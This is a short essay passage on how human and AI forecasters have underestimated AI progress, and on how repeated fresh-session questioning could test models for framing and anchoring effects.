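So far, AI forecasters seem to have made the same error as people when predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten says that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before OpenAI claimed to have solved one. This could be a single run of bad luck. Another possible explanation is that starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, which works well in most fields, works badly for AI.

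Asking a model to adopt a different outlook doesn't solve the problem. Experts at the institute told the blog that when they asked an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress, it raised its estimates on every AI question without working out what that progress would imply. A person who answered this way would be replacing the question asked with "how would an enthusiast feel about this?"

These errors are in one way easier to study in AI systems than in people, because researchers can start a fresh session for each version of a question, whereas a person remembers the versions they have already answered. Researchers could ask a leading model thousands of times when machines will be able to do all tasks or all occupations. They could ask for a year or a probability, and show the model an expert's date in only some sessions. They would need new wordings, because the model may have read the published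 survey. If its answers changed with the wording or the expert's date, it would be showing the same framing effects and anchoring as people. If they stayed the same, the model would be more consistent than the experts, but its answers could still be wrong.
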